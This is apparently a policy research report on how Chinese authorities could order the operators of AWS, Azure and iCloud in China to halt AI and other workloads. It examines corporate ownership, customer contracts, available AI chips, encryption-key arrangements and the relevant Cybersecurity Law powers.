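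The case is weaker evidence about technical control. Sinnet asked customers to remove the software themselves, and news coverage reported only a threatened shutdown. If Sinnet had needed to carry out a shutdown, it might have used its own administrators or asked Amazon's engineers for help. The instruction applied to a whole class of software, so Sinnet could send it to customers without identifying who was using a VPN. To carry out an order to stop one company's AI training, Sinnet would have to find the right machines.

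### AI services in the two regions

AWS offered a modest range of AI services in China in early 2026. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Services by Region* (2026), updated on 28 February, lists SageMaker, a service for building, training and running machine learning models, in both the Beijing and Ningxia regions. Transcribe, which turns speech into text, was also available in both. Personalize, which generates recommendations, was available only in Beijing, and Polly, which turns text into speech, only in Ningxia. The list did not include Bedrock, AWS's main family of generative AI services.

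Part of Bedrock arrived on 29 September 2026, when AWS launched Bedrock AgentCore in both regions. AgentCore is a platform for running AI agents, programs in which a model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. IT168's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore在亚马逊云科技中国区域正式可用，助力企业加速AI Agent规模化部署* (2026) describes six functions that were available from the first day:

- Runtime runs each agent session in its own isolated virtual machine and can grow from zero to hundreds of thousands of sessions at once.
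- Gateway connects agents to tools and can limit each user's requests, connection rate and consumption of tokens, the small units of text that models process.
- Identity controls who may call an agent and stores the credentials that the agent uses to enter other systems.
- Browser Tools lets agents visit websites and fill in forms.
- Code Interpreter lets agents write and run code in a closed environment.
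- Observability records what agents do, so that the customer can trace their steps.

AgentCore creates more places to intervene than an ordinary virtual machine does. For example, withdrawing an agent's credentials could keep it out of a company's database while leaving the agent running. But AWS presents these functions as tools for customers. Whether staff at Sinnet or NWCD could use them on a customer's agents without the customer's help depends on the administrator rights Amazon has given those staff.

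AgentCore also works with any model, so an agent in Beijing could rely on a model running in another company's data center. If Sinnet stopped the agent, the model would continue to serve its other users. If the model's host cut off access, the agent would keep running but could do little until its owner connected it to another model.

The two regions had more than 2,800 services and features in total by November 2026, according to IT168. NWCD also ran AWS's Marketplace, an online shop for software. AWS pointed customers to local partners' products for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. A Chinese company other than the operator or Amazon may therefore control a chatbot's filter, and officials who objected only to some of the chatbot's answers might go to that company or the customer first.

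### The AI chips customers can rent

The AI chips AWS has announced for China are mostly modest. AWS brought NVIDIA's V100, then a leading chip for training, to Beijing before the Ningxia region opened (Amazon Web Services, 2017). It added the smaller T4 in both regions (Amazon Web Services, 2020), then its own Inferentia chip, which is designed to run finished models (Amazon Web Services, *Amazon EC2 Inf1 instances based on Amazon Inferentia is now available*, 2021). The most recent addition appears to be NVIDIA's A10G, which AWS offered for both training and running models (Amazon Web Services, 2024).

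| Chip | AWS machine type | Announced for China | Region | Maximum chips per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | P3 | October 2017 | Beijing | 8 |
| NVIDIA T4 | G4 | January 2020 | Both | 8 |
| Amazon Inferentia | Inf1 | April 2021 | Both | 16 |
| NVIDIA A10G | G5 | April 2024 | Both | 8 |

These are launch announcements, so they do not show what is available today. The Chinese product page, Amazon Web Services' *Amazon EC2*, lists machines with T4 and Inferentia chips. AWS may have added newer chips with less publicity.

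The largest T4 machine has eight chips with 128 GiB of memory between them. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that the model learns. By this rough estimate, one machine could train a model of at most about 8 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because training also needs working memory. Running a finished model takes far less memory, typically two bytes per parameter or fewer.

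Customers can link many machines to train a larger model, but older chips make this slow and expensive. Unless the two regions have much newer hardware than AWS has announced, their AI workloads probably consist mainly of running agents and finished models and training fairly small ones. An order to Sinnet or NWCD to stop AI workloads would therefore be more likely to interrupt a company's customer service than the training of a leading model.

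## Microsoft Azure under 21Vianet

Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology has run all of Azure in mainland China since the service opened commercially there in 2014, whereas AWS has a different operator in each of its two Chinese regions. A single halt order to Blue Cloud could therefore cover all of a customer's machines in the Chinese version of Azure.

### The companies called 21Vianet

Microsoft's documentation and Blue Cloud's own contracts shorten the operator's name to "21Vianet". That word is also part of the name of Blue Cloud's parent company, and the whole group was called 21Vianet before it became VNET.

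| Name in use | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "21Vianet" in Azure's name and contracts | Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology | Runs and sells Azure in China |
| Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center | The same | Owns all of Blue Cloud |
| 21Vianet Technology | Beijing Yiyun Network Technology | One of the companies that the group controls by contract |
| 21Vianet Group | VNET Group | The group's parent, listed on Nasdaq |

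An older VNET annual report lists Beijing Yiyun among the group's variable interest entities (VIEs), which VNET controls by contract. Because VNET has foreign investors, Blue Cloud and its direct parent almost certainly belong to this part of the group.

Blue Cloud's direct parent has probably changed its name as well. Information security certificates from the standards body BSI cover data centers in Beijing and Shanghai owned or run by "Beijing VNET Broadband Data Center". If this is the same company, Blue Cloud's parent has data centers of its own. Microsoft does not identify the buildings Azure uses in its description of the service. If Azure is in the parent's buildings, Blue Cloud could have the power cut without asking an outside landlord.

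The VNET group is much bigger than its Azure business, with more than 7,000 corporate customers and operations in over 30 Chinese cities. Its revenue in 2025 was about 9.95 billion yuan, of which data centers brought in 7.43 billion, according to Lee's *AI computing demand drives VNET revenue up 20 in 2025*. Fees from running Microsoft's cloud presumably fall within the remaining 2.5 billion. VNET could probably survive a break with Microsoft, but Blue Cloud would have little left to sell.

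### Who controls VNET

In September 2026, affiliates of the Chinese battery maker CATL completed the purchase of about 38.1% of VNET's ordinary shares for about $942 million, according to 每经网's *世纪互联宣布宁德时代关联方战略投资完成交割 推进算电协同* (2026). 每经网 also reported that VNET's founder, Sheng Chen, would remain in control.

Chen owns far fewer shares than the buyers do. He holds roughly 6% of the shares, according to figures in his *Schedule 13D* (2026), a disclosure that large shareholders of US-listed companies must file. His shares carry about 18% of the votes because most of those votes come from a class of shares with ten votes each. An agreement with the buyers also lets him direct how they vote up to half of their shares on certain matters, which brings his total to at most 34.3% of the votes.

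That is well short of a majority, but Chen also holds all 60,000 of VNET's Class C shares, and the company needs that class's consent for certain corporate decisions. The buyers have some influence too. Their nominee, CATL executive Fuqiang Wang, has joined the board, according to Telecompaper's *Vnet adds CATL executive to board of directors*.

Blue Cloud runs the service, so officials would have little reason to send a halt order to Chen or CATL. But Blue Cloud's managers ultimately answer to VNET, and if they hesitated to obey, officials could press VNET's leaders to overrule them. Microsoft owns no shares in Blue Cloud, so it could not block this as a shareholder.

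### The cloud licence and the dispute of 2017

Blue Cloud operates and sells Azure in China, so it is the company most likely to hold the IDC licence and the permission for IRCS, the public cloud part of that licence. Microsoft's description of the service names Blue Cloud in both roles but does not identify the licence holder.

The date of the IRCS permission is also uncertain. If Blue Cloud kept to MIIT's timetable, it received the permission between March 2016, when the IRCS category took effect, and the end of 2017.

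In May 2017, Chris Capossela, Microsoft's chief marketing officer, told an investor conference in Boston that Azure was the only American public cloud operating legally in China. When pressed, he said that Microsoft had a joint venture with a partner that the Chinese government recognised. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made similar comments over the previous year, according to *Microsoft Again Claims Most-Favored Cloud Status in China* (Darrow, 2017).

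Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called any claim that AWS was operating illegally "completely untrue". She pointed out that Sinnet operated AWS's Beijing region just as 21Vianet operated Azure, and said both met the requirements for foreign clouds. IBM said it too had been operating legally in China for two and a half years. IBM also worked with 21Vianet, so the choice of partner could not have made Microsoft unique.

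Leong had the stronger argument. "Joint venture" was at best a loose description of Microsoft's arrangement, because a Chinese parent company owns all of Blue Cloud.

Microsoft had a cleaner record because it had used a Chinese operator since Azure's commercial launch, while AWS had started without one. If Amazon sold hardware in November 2017 to help Sinnet qualify for a cloud licence, Leong's assurance that Sinnet already met the requirements was somewhat premature. But existing operators had until the end of the year to comply, so it is hard to justify calling AWS illegal.

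### What Microsoft supplies

Microsoft licenses the Azure software and brand to Blue Cloud and provides technical support. Microsoft acknowledges that the Chinese service has fewer features than the global one, but says the gap is narrowing and that it aims to close it.

Some of the differences affect AI. Azure Machine Learning, a service for training and running models, is available in China, but Microsoft documents its features there separately. Microsoft also says that customers in China cannot use the service with Arc-enabled Kubernetes, a system that lets Azure manage groups of machines outside its own data centers. Customers therefore have one less way to run training on their own servers through Azure, so more of their Azure Machine Learning work should run on machines that Blue Cloud can reach.

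Microsoft also writes the documentation and decides which new features to release in China, and it may be able to withdraw technology that Blue Cloud already uses. Blue Cloud's staff can learn to operate the software well without being able to rewrite it, and knowing how to operate it is usually enough to carry out a halt order.

### How the Chinese cloud is separate

Microsoft calls Azure in China a "physically separated instance" of its cloud services. The Chinese service has its own data centers and its own systems for signing in, managing machines and storing data.

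The Chinese sign-in and management systems have their own internet addresses. Microsoft's command-line tools connect to the global cloud unless the customer sets them to use the Chinese one. A command to stop a machine in Shanghai would therefore fail if the customer sent it to the global management service.

Accounts are separate too, as they are at AWS, so Microsoft could not stop a customer's Chinese workloads simply by suspending that customer's global account. But Microsoft offers a setting that lets organisations in different Azure clouds invite each other's users as guests. A guest can work with the host organisation's resources, though the two accounts remain separate.

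Despite the separation, customers can sign in to the Chinese portal from anywhere in the world, so someone abroad could undo a halt that relied on the customer's cooperation. If officials told a German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary to stop a training run and its staff shut down the machines, an administrator at head office in Germany could restart them within minutes. To prevent this, officials would need Blue Cloud to suspend the account or block it from starting machines.

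Blue Cloud's network is also partly separate from the rest of VNET's. Each large network on the internet has a number that other networks use to send traffic to it. Blue Cloud has its own, but Netify's *21Vianet Blue Cloud* also associates it with the wider 21Vianet network's number. Telecom carriers could in principle cut off many customers at once by refusing traffic for Blue Cloud's number. But if some of Blue Cloud's services use the wider network's number, the carriers would also have to block individual address ranges or disconnect VNET's other customers.

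None of this evidence shows who can administer the Chinese cloud from the inside. Even with a separate control plane at separate addresses, Blue Cloud's staff may hold all the powerful administrator accounts, or Microsoft's engineers may hold some of them.

### The November 2026 outage

A large Microsoft failure in November 2026 affected Microsoft 365, the company's email and office services, and offers a rough test of this separation. Blue Cloud provides both Azure and Microsoft's online software in China, so the failure is relevant to how the partnership works, but it is only indirect evidence about Azure's virtual machines.

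According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the cause was a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle network traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. On 12 November, three things happened together:

- planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers;
- traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had shifted to the same gateways;
- use in North America was at its daily peak.

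Microsoft says its systems could normally have handled this combination. With the defect, servers stopped responding under the extra load. The service automatically moved traffic elsewhere as it lost capacity, and the problem spread. Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that a Microsoft executive described a "cascading failure" involving a bug the company had seen before.

*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the outage affected organisations around the world and lasted just under a day for some of them. No email was lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Chinese state media presented China as an exception. CGTN's *The Microsoft outage China barely felt* (2026), published on 13 November, described the failure as global in reach but not in impact, and drew a lesson about data sovereignty.

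Microsoft's explanation makes the Chinese claim plausible. If the Chinese service has its own gateways, the global system could not have moved excess traffic onto them, so the overload would not have reached them.

The time of day does not fully explain why China apparently avoided the outage. CGTN reported that it began at about 4:17 p.m. UTC on Thursday, or 12:17 a.m. on Friday in Beijing, so Chinese offices were closed for the first hours. But an outage of nearly 24 hours would have lasted through all of Friday's working day, and a Chinese service that depended on the failed gateways should have had noticeable problems.

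CGTN's account has weaknesses. CGTN is a state broadcaster and was arguing for data sovereignty, so it had a reason to emphasise how little China suffered. Many Chinese organisations use domestic email and office software and would have noticed nothing even if Microsoft's Chinese service had failed completely. Chinese offices of multinationals that use global Microsoft 365 accounts may well have lost their email, as users elsewhere did.

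Even if the Chinese service had no failures that day, that would be evidence only about how failures spread. A technical boundary that keeps overloaded traffic out of China might not keep out a Microsoft engineer with a valid login. The absence of failures also wouldn't show that the Chinese service runs different software, since its gateways could have the same Windows defect but never reach the load that triggers it.

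### Customer contracts

The contract a customer signs for Azure in China depends on how it buys the service. 21Vianet's *Legal Information* (2023) lists an Online Services Standard Agreement for customers who buy through the website and an Online Services Premium Agreement for those who buy through a sales team. Large customers can also buy through a reseller, in which case they sign a version of the premium agreement with 21Vianet and a separate commercial contract with the reseller.

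In each case the customer has a contract with Blue Cloud, so officials would not need the reseller's help to stop a workload. The reseller might still be useful if it managed the customer's machines or knew what they were for.

Both main agreements include 21Vianet's Online Services Terms, which contain an acceptable use policy. Such policies list forbidden uses, and providers typically reserve the right to suspend customers who break them. The legal overview does not set out Blue Cloud's grounds for suspension, its notice periods or what happens to a suspended customer's data, and these may differ from the detailed clauses in Sinnet's and NWCD's agreements. The missing detail matters most for a customer that has broken no rule, since an acceptable use policy alone might not justify suspending it.

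Microsoft's guidance on Chinese law is more specific about one situation, involving websites, in which Blue Cloud may cut off a customer under the authority of the police.

### The 30-day police filing rule

A company that opens a website on Azure in China must make two filings, the first with MIIT before the site goes online. Microsoft says that a domain name without this filing is not allowed online, and that a filed domain name must lead to the internet address in the filing.

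The second filing is with the police. A Ministry of Public Security regulation requires the website's owner to file within 30 days of the site's launch with the public security authority where the company actually operates. Microsoft warns that if the owner misses the deadline, Blue Cloud will take measures that may include suspending access, in line with the law and the police's requirements.

For example, a company that launched a chatbot website on 1 March would have until 31 March to file. After that, Blue Cloud could make the site unreachable. The company's virtual machines might keep running and its data would remain, so it could complete the filing and ask Blue Cloud to restore access.

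The rule makes Blue Cloud responsible for enforcing a police requirement and gives Microsoft no role. It also makes suspending access part of Blue Cloud's ordinary work, which the company would presumably want to do without calling Microsoft's engineers each time. But the guidance only describes what Blue Cloud will do and gives no examples of actual suspensions. It also leaves open whether Blue Cloud checks for missing filings itself or waits for the police to report them.

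The rule would do little to stop AI training, which needs no public website. A company could also offer a chatbot through a phone app that connects to Azure without web pages, and whether that counted as a website would depend on how officials applied the filing rules. To stop either workload through Blue Cloud, an authority would need other legal grounds and a way to identify the customer's account. Azure's real-name checks, like those at AWS, help with identification.

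A broader shutdown would be riskier for the authorities than suspending a single AI company's account, which would leave other customers' systems running. Microsoft recommends the Chinese service to operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy, transport and finance companies, because the law requires them to keep important data in China. It suggests that customers without such obligations may prefer its global cloud. If customers follow this advice, a relatively high share of the systems in Blue Cloud's data centers are ones that officials would not want to interrupt.

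## Apple's iCloud under GCBD

iCloud stores photos, contacts and settings from an iPhone, syncs changes to the owner's other devices, and keeps a backup of the phone. Because iCloud doesn't rent out computing power, a halt order would cut users off from their accounts, email and backups, but their phones would keep working with the data stored on them.

App developers can also store their users' data in iCloud. If a chatbot app used iCloud to sync conversation history, an iCloud shutdown would stop the syncing, but the model would keep running because it is hosted in another company's data center.

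### The handover of February 2018

*Apple starts storing user data on servers in China* (Smith, 2014) reported that Apple had begun keeping Chinese users' data on mainland servers belonging to the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Apple still ran the service itself.

On 12 July 2017, Apple signed a framework agreement with the government of Guizhou, a province in south-western China. Apple would invest up to $1 billion in new data centers, and Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the province, would operate them, according to China Daily's *Apple to cooperate with Guizhou for cloud services* (2017). GCBD became Apple's only partner for iCloud on the mainland, and the service would carry both brands. A month later, the province formed a committee of about ten officials, including its executive vice governor, to speed up the project (Fortune, 2017). GCBD's provincial ownership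 distinguishes it from AWS's Beijing operator, which is a listed company, and Azure's, which belongs to a listed group.

Apple announced the handover on 10 January 2018, and it took effect on 28 February. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) described GCBD as managing the data center and Apple as providing technology support. GCBD also took over the legal and financial relationship with users.

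Apple said that new Chinese rules required local companies to operate cloud services and that the partnership would make iCloud faster and more reliable. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018) considered both explanations almost certainly true. But Apple also said, in a statement that MacRumors (2018) quoted, "While we advocated against iCloud being subject to these laws, we were ultimately unsuccessful."

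According to Kankanews, Apple would move an account to GCBD only if its systems had recorded that the user had seen or accepted at least one notice about the change. Accounts that still had no such record at midnight on 28 February would stay behind, deactivated but with their data intact. Apple could therefore deactivate a defined group of accounts without deleting their data, as a reversible halt order would require. But Apple was acting on its own system, so this is not evidence that GCBD's staff can do the same.

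GCBD's own data center was not yet ready. At the end of June 2018, it signed an infrastructure agreement with China Telecom, according to China Telecom's *云上贵州联手中国电信 国家存储网络为iCloud打造毫秒级体验* (2018). MacRumors' *Apple's Chinese iCloud Data Moved to Servers Managed by State-Owned Mobile Operator* (2018) reported that GCBD then moved all mainland users' data to the carrier's Tianyi cloud and that Apple confirmed the change.

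China Telecom's storage software links storage pools in different cities, so users can reach the same files through any of them. The carrier had deployed it in more than 20 cities. If iCloud used many of those pools, cutting their power would have meant sending crews to several cities. A China Telecom administrator could probably have blocked GCBD's access to the storage remotely.

GCBD expected the Guizhou data center to open by early 2020, according to China Services Info's *China Telecom signs deal with Apple iCloud* (2018). Data Center Map's *Apple Guiyang Data Center* dates the opening to May 2021. The terms of service still allow GCBD to store users' content on other providers' servers, so China Telecom may hold some of it.

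### Which company "GCBD" is

The name GCBD now also refers to a company other than the one that took over iCloud in 2018. *Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Takes Over iCloud in China's Mainland* (Dou, 2018) identifies the earlier company as Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Industry Development Co. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, which Apple last revised on 14 September 2026, names the operator as AIPO Cloud (Guizhou) Technology Co., Ltd. and calls it "GCBD".

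Apple was using the AIPO name by May 2021, when The Hacker News (2021) quoted it from an Apple support page. The switch therefore happened within about three years after the handover.

AIPO is probably a separate company rather than a new name for the old one. A registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Industry Development under its original name and initials. The entry lists Guizhou's Covid-19 health code among the company's projects, so the company was still using its old name in 2020 or later. In September 2025, *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators* (Liu, 2025) still called Guizhou-Cloud Big Data Group the exclusive operator of iCloud on the mainland and did not mention AIPO.

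AIPO may be a subsidiary or sister company that the Guizhou-Cloud group uses for iCloud, which would explain these facts. The terms let GCBD transfer the customer agreement to a wholly owned subsidiary at any time. If the 2018 terms had the same clause, the original company could have used it to transfer its customer agreements to AIPO. But Apple's terms do not name AIPO's shareholders, so the province's ownership of AIPO is an inference.

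Liu dates the founding of Guizhou-Cloud to February 2018, seven months after Guizhou-Cloud Big Data appeared as Apple's partner in the framework agreement. Guizhou-Cloud is presumably a newer parent of Guizhou-Cloud Big Data or a reorganised version of it.

A formal order to suspend a user would most naturally go to AIPO, because it is the party to the contract. If AIPO belongs to the group, provincial leaders could also give the instruction through its owner. The group's managers are close to those leaders. Its chairman was previously vice mayor of Guiyang, the provincial capital, and managers with such careers would have little reason to resist an official order. In September 2025 the province was investigating the chairman for alleged violations of discipline and law, but Liu's report does not connect the case with iCloud.

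### What GCBD and Apple can each cut off

iCloud users in mainland China have a contract with GCBD. Chinese law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing. Elsewhere, under Apple's *Welcome to iCloud* terms, users have a contract with Apple, which provides the service itself.

This contract still gives Apple a role, whereas the AWS agreements leave out Amazon's companies. Apple's subsidiary in Guizhou may support GCBD "from time to time", and other Apple companies, including Apple Inc. in California, may also assist. When they do, Apple has "a legal position equivalent to an additional party", and references to GCBD also cover Apple, but only to the extent of its support.

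Apple provides the Apple Account, which is not part of GCBD's service. People use this login on all their Apple devices and need it to sign in to iCloud. Under the termination clause, VII.B, GCBD and Apple may immediately terminate or suspend a user's access to "the Service and Account, respectively", without prior notice. The grounds include a request or order from law enforcement, a court or another government agency, as well as cases where providing the service to the user is, or may become, unlawful.

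The word "respectively" most naturally means that GCBD suspends iCloud and Apple suspends the account. Police who wanted to cut off one person completely may therefore need both companies to act. If only GCBD acted, the person would lose access to stored photos, backups and iCloud email but could presumably still sign in to the App Store. If only Apple acted, the person could not sign in to iCloud, but GCBD would still hold the data, and devices already signed in might keep syncing until the software next checked the account.

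Apple's cooperation could also matter if a suspended user tried to leave GCBD's service. A user who changes an account's region from mainland China to another country authorises GCBD to move the stored content to Apple, which then becomes the provider. GCBD could presumably refuse to move a suspended user's data, but if the Apple Account still worked, the user might be able to start again, with empty storage, under Apple's own service. Apple or GCBD may already have a way to prevent this, because the terms allow for restrictions on changing region.

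GCBD may remove individual items that break the law or the agreement, without giving notice or suspending the account. It could also stop the whole service at short notice, because the usual 30 days' warning of a serious change does not apply where government action makes giving that warning unreasonable.

The companies delete a terminated account's data after an unspecified "period of time". The terms do not provide for deleting data because an account is suspended, but they let GCBD delete a device's backups if the device has not made a new one for 180 days. A phone presumably cannot back up to a suspended account, so users could lose their backups if a suspension lasted more than 180 days, even if no official had asked for deletion, unless the suspension order told GCBD to keep them.

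The best evidence on who runs the servers comes from internal Apple documents about the planned Chinese system, which The New York Times obtained. According to a passage quoted in Gruber (2021), GCBD's employees would have physical control of the servers, while Apple's would largely monitor the operation from outside China. Under that plan, GCBD could shut off the servers without anyone's permission. Suspending a single user, however, is done in software. If Apple's staff abroad held the necessary administrator rights, GCBD would need their help or a tool supplied by Apple. The documents describe a plan, and the division of work may have changed since.

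### The dispute over the encryption keys

Apple encrypts iCloud data, so anyone who copied files from a server would also need the keys to read them. Until 2018, Apple kept all iCloud keys in the United States, where American law governed official requests for them. When it handed mainland iCloud operations to GCBD that year, it moved the keys for mainland accounts to China.

Amnesty International objected that this made it "all but inevitable" that the company would have to hand over readable data whenever a request complied with Chinese law. Amnesty argued that checking whether a request was lawful gave users little protection because Chinese law protected privacy and free expression poorly. Other activists recalled that Yahoo had given Chinese authorities user data that led to prison sentences for two democracy advocates, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Privacy concerns raised as Apple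 moves iCloud keys to China*.

In May 2021, Jack Nicas and two colleagues at The New York Times published an investigation that drew on Apple's internal documents. According to the shortened version in the Bangkok Post, Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, and the keys were in the same data centers as the data. Security experts and Apple engineers told the reporters that Apple's compromises had made it nearly impossible for the company to keep the Chinese government out. Apple replied that it still controlled the keys, had never compromised its users' security, and used more advanced encryption in China than in other countries.

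Both accounts can be true, because they concern different kinds of control. Apple may decide which software can use a key while GCBD's technicians have access to the machine that contains it, called a hardware security module. Apple's control then depends on how well the module resists tampering by someone who can open it. Apple usually buys these modules from Thales, a French company. China would not approve the Thales devices, so Apple built its own, according to the Times passage in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position as It Observes Laws*.

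*A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (2021) reports two possible reasons for the refusal, both suggested by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University: China may have distrusted Western hardware, or found the Thales devices too hard to get into. Green told the Times that physical control of the hardware by Chinese intelligence was a threat a company had to avoid.

Amnesty's objection was about legal compulsion, so even perfect technical control would not answer it. The Times reported that Apple had ceded legal ownership of mainland customers' data to GCBD and that Chinese authorities sent their requests to GCBD. American law bars American companies from giving data to Chinese law enforcement, and a person who helped create the arrangement told the newspaper that Apple believed it provided a legal shield. That shield protects Apple from liability in the United States but does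 not stop GCBD from disclosing what it can read. The terms that the Times examined gave Apple and GCBD access to everything users stored. The current terms are less categorical, stating that GCBD "may have access" and may disclose content under applicable law.

Gruber argued that Apple had no real alternative, since China would have shut down iCloud and probably banned Apple's devices if the company had refused. *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* also quotes the writer Mike Rockwell, who proposed that Apple make its products less dependent on iCloud by letting people store their data on a device at home. That would also have protected users from a halt order, because GCBD could not suspend those devices.

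The encryption keys matter less for a halt order than for surveillance, because GCBD does not need to read a file to delete it or block its owner's access.

### Advanced Data Protection

Apple's *iCloud data security overview* describes two levels of encryption. Under the standard setting, 15 categories of data, including passwords and health records, are end-to-end encrypted, meaning only the user's devices hold the keys. For most other data, including photos and device backups, the keys are in data centers, and Apple can use them to decrypt the data.

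The optional Advanced Data Protection setting raises the number of end-to-end encrypted data categories to 25, adding device backups, photos, notes and iCloud Drive files. Email, contacts and calendars are not end-to-end encrypted because they have to work with other companies' systems. Apple also holds the keys to some metadata, such as the dates and sizes of backups and the serial numbers of the devices that made them.

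The setting appears to be available to mainland accounts. The current GCBD terms include it for all accounts except children's accounts and those managed by organisations, and Apple's security overview lists no exception for China. These are Apple's own descriptions, and they don't include figures for how many mainland users have turned it on.

The location of the data centers should matter much less for a user who has turned on this setting. Officials could still obtain the person's email and descriptive information, but GCBD would have only unreadable copies of the photos and backups. The setting does not protect against a halt, because even a user who holds the only keys needs GCBD's servers to supply the encrypted files.

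### Chinese requests in Apple's figures

Twice a year Apple publishes the number of government requests it receives. The newest figures for mainland China cover July to December 2025.

| Subject of the request | Requests | Items the requests named | Requests that produced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 1,260 | 422,030 devices | 1,189 |
| Accounts | 441 | 2,461 accounts | 388 |
| Payment cards and similar | 109 | 2,131 identifiers | 90 |
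| Publishers of apps and other content | 24 | Not given | 9 |
| Emergencies | 3 | Not given | 1 |

Apple attributes the high number of devices mainly to tax investigations. In device requests, authorities generally seek the identity of a device's owner or the device's connections to Apple's services. The account requests are more relevant to iCloud. Authorities received only details such as names, addresses and connection records in 95 of them, and content, which can include photos, email, backups, contacts or calendars, in 293. Apple challenged or rejected three account requests.

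These disclosures have become far more common. Apple said in 2021 that it had provided iCloud content in nine cases since GCBD took over, according to AppleInsider's *Report details security compromises Apple has made to placate China*. The requests have also become narrower. TechNode (2020) reported that China made 25 account requests covering nearly 15,700 accounts in the first half of 2019, an average of more than 600 accounts each. In late 2025 the average was under six, which looks more like investigations of particular people.

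Apple's count may not include every request that GCBD receives. Apple defines its figures as requests it received, but the Times reported that Chinese authorities go to GCBD. The outcomes of these requests suggest that the count includes at least some of GCBD's disclosures. Apple says that foreign requests for content must comply with American privacy law, and most countries receive very little. Germany received content in 2 of 3,121 requests and Japan in none of 843. China received it in two thirds of its requests, a higher share than the United States. However, Brazil received it in about half, so a local operator is not the only possible explanation for a high share.

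All of these requests were for information. Apple reports requests to restrict or delete accounts separately, and says that any country missing from that list made none. China is missing for late 2025, so by Apple's count, Chinese agencies did not ask it to restrict or delete an Apple Account in those six months. They may have asked GCBD to suspend people's iCloud service, which Apple might not count in this category.

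Apple's policy on such requests is also stricter than the GCBD terms. Except in verified cases of child endangerment, Apple requires a court order showing that someone used the account unlawfully. The GCBD terms allow a cut-off on the request of any government agency alone. If Apple applies its worldwide policy in China, a ministry that wanted to suspend people who had broken no law would be more likely to succeed with GCBD than with Apple.

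Chinese authorities have gotten Apple to remove apps from the App Store, which GCBD does not run. Apple removed 1,307 apps at China's request in 2024, compared with 171 for Russia, the next-highest country, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. The Times reported that Apple resisted a Chinese order in 2012 to remove the newspaper's own apps, then removed them five years later.

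## Which Chinese orders could stop workloads, and whom they bind

Six Chinese laws and regulations could support a halt order, but lawmakers wrote none of them to control AI computing. An authority would have to use a power meant for something else, such as policing banned content or protecting network security. Most of these powers cover the licensed operator, but it is usually harder to establish whether a workload meets the conditions for using them. A public chatbot that produces banned content easily meets them, while a private training run that has harmed nobody probably doesn't.

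### The Cybersecurity Law

China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law is the core of its rules on network security, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026 with higher fines and new article numbers, so older guides cite different article numbers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the amended text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

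The amendment added Article 20, on AI, which promotes research and the building of computing power. The article also calls for risk monitoring and security supervision, but it does not empower any authority to stop a workload.

Most of the law's duties fall on "network operators", which Article 76 defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A network is any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, so a cloud region qualifies. Sinnet, NWCD, Blue Cloud and AIPO (now called GCBD in Apple's terms) all provide network services to their customers. That makes them network operators, whoever owns the buildings and servers.

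**Orders to stop transmission.** Under Article 52, the Cyberspace Administration and other responsible departments can require a network operator to stop transmitting information that the law prohibits, delete it and keep records. Article 49 requires the operator to do the same without an order if it discovers the information itself. This power suits a chatbot that gives users banned political content, but not a training run, which publishes nothing. Even for a chatbot, the operator could comply by blocking the website and leaving the machines on.

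Under Article 69, the authority first orders the operator to correct the violation and may fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the operator still refuses, the fine rises to as much as 2 million yuan, and the authority may suspend the business or revoke its licence. In exceptionally severe cases, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million for each responsible person. Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million, or 0.1% of VNET's 2025 revenue, so the operator's managers would worry much more about losing the licence and about their own fines.

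Article 58 is more flexible. If departments of a provincial or higher government find that a network has a fairly significant security risk, or that an incident has occurred, they may summon the operator's legal representative or the person in charge. The operator must then take the measures the departments require and remove the danger. Under Article 57, operators can also be required to take technical measures after an incident.

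Neither article mentions stopping a customer's computing, but "measures" is broad enough to include it. The definition of cybersecurity is more restrictive, covering keeping networks stable, protecting their data, and preventing attacks, intrusions and illegal use. It would include an AI agent in Beijing that was breaking into other companies' systems, but would be much harder to apply to a model that its owner was training in secret and that might one day help someone make a weapon.

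Article 58 has no penalty of its own. Officials would probably treat a refusal to comply as a failure to deal with security risks under Article 27. For that failure, Article 61 provides for fines of up to 10 million yuan but not suspension of business.

Article 29 forbids anyone to provide technical support to people they know are endangering cybersecurity. If the police told Sinnet that a customer was using its machines to attack other networks, Sinnet could no longer claim not to know. It would probably have to stop serving that customer even without a formal halt order, assuming that renting out machines counts as technical support. The police can fine a company up to 1 million yuan for a violation and detain the staff responsible for up to 15 days.

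**Assistance to the police.** Article 30 requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The police could use it to make an operator identify the account behind a workload. It is less clear whether they could also use it to have the workload stopped, because the article concerns help with the agencies' own activities. The amended law sets no specific fine for refusing, but its general provisions on public order offences and crimes might apply.

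**Regional network restrictions.** Article 60 allows temporary measures, such as limits on network communications, in specified regions (parts of the country, not cloud regions). The State Council must decide on or approve them, and they must be necessary for national security and public order or for dealing with a major incident. The article doesn't say who must carry them out, but the telecom carriers are the obvious candidates. Like any network cut, the restrictions would do little to stop a training run.

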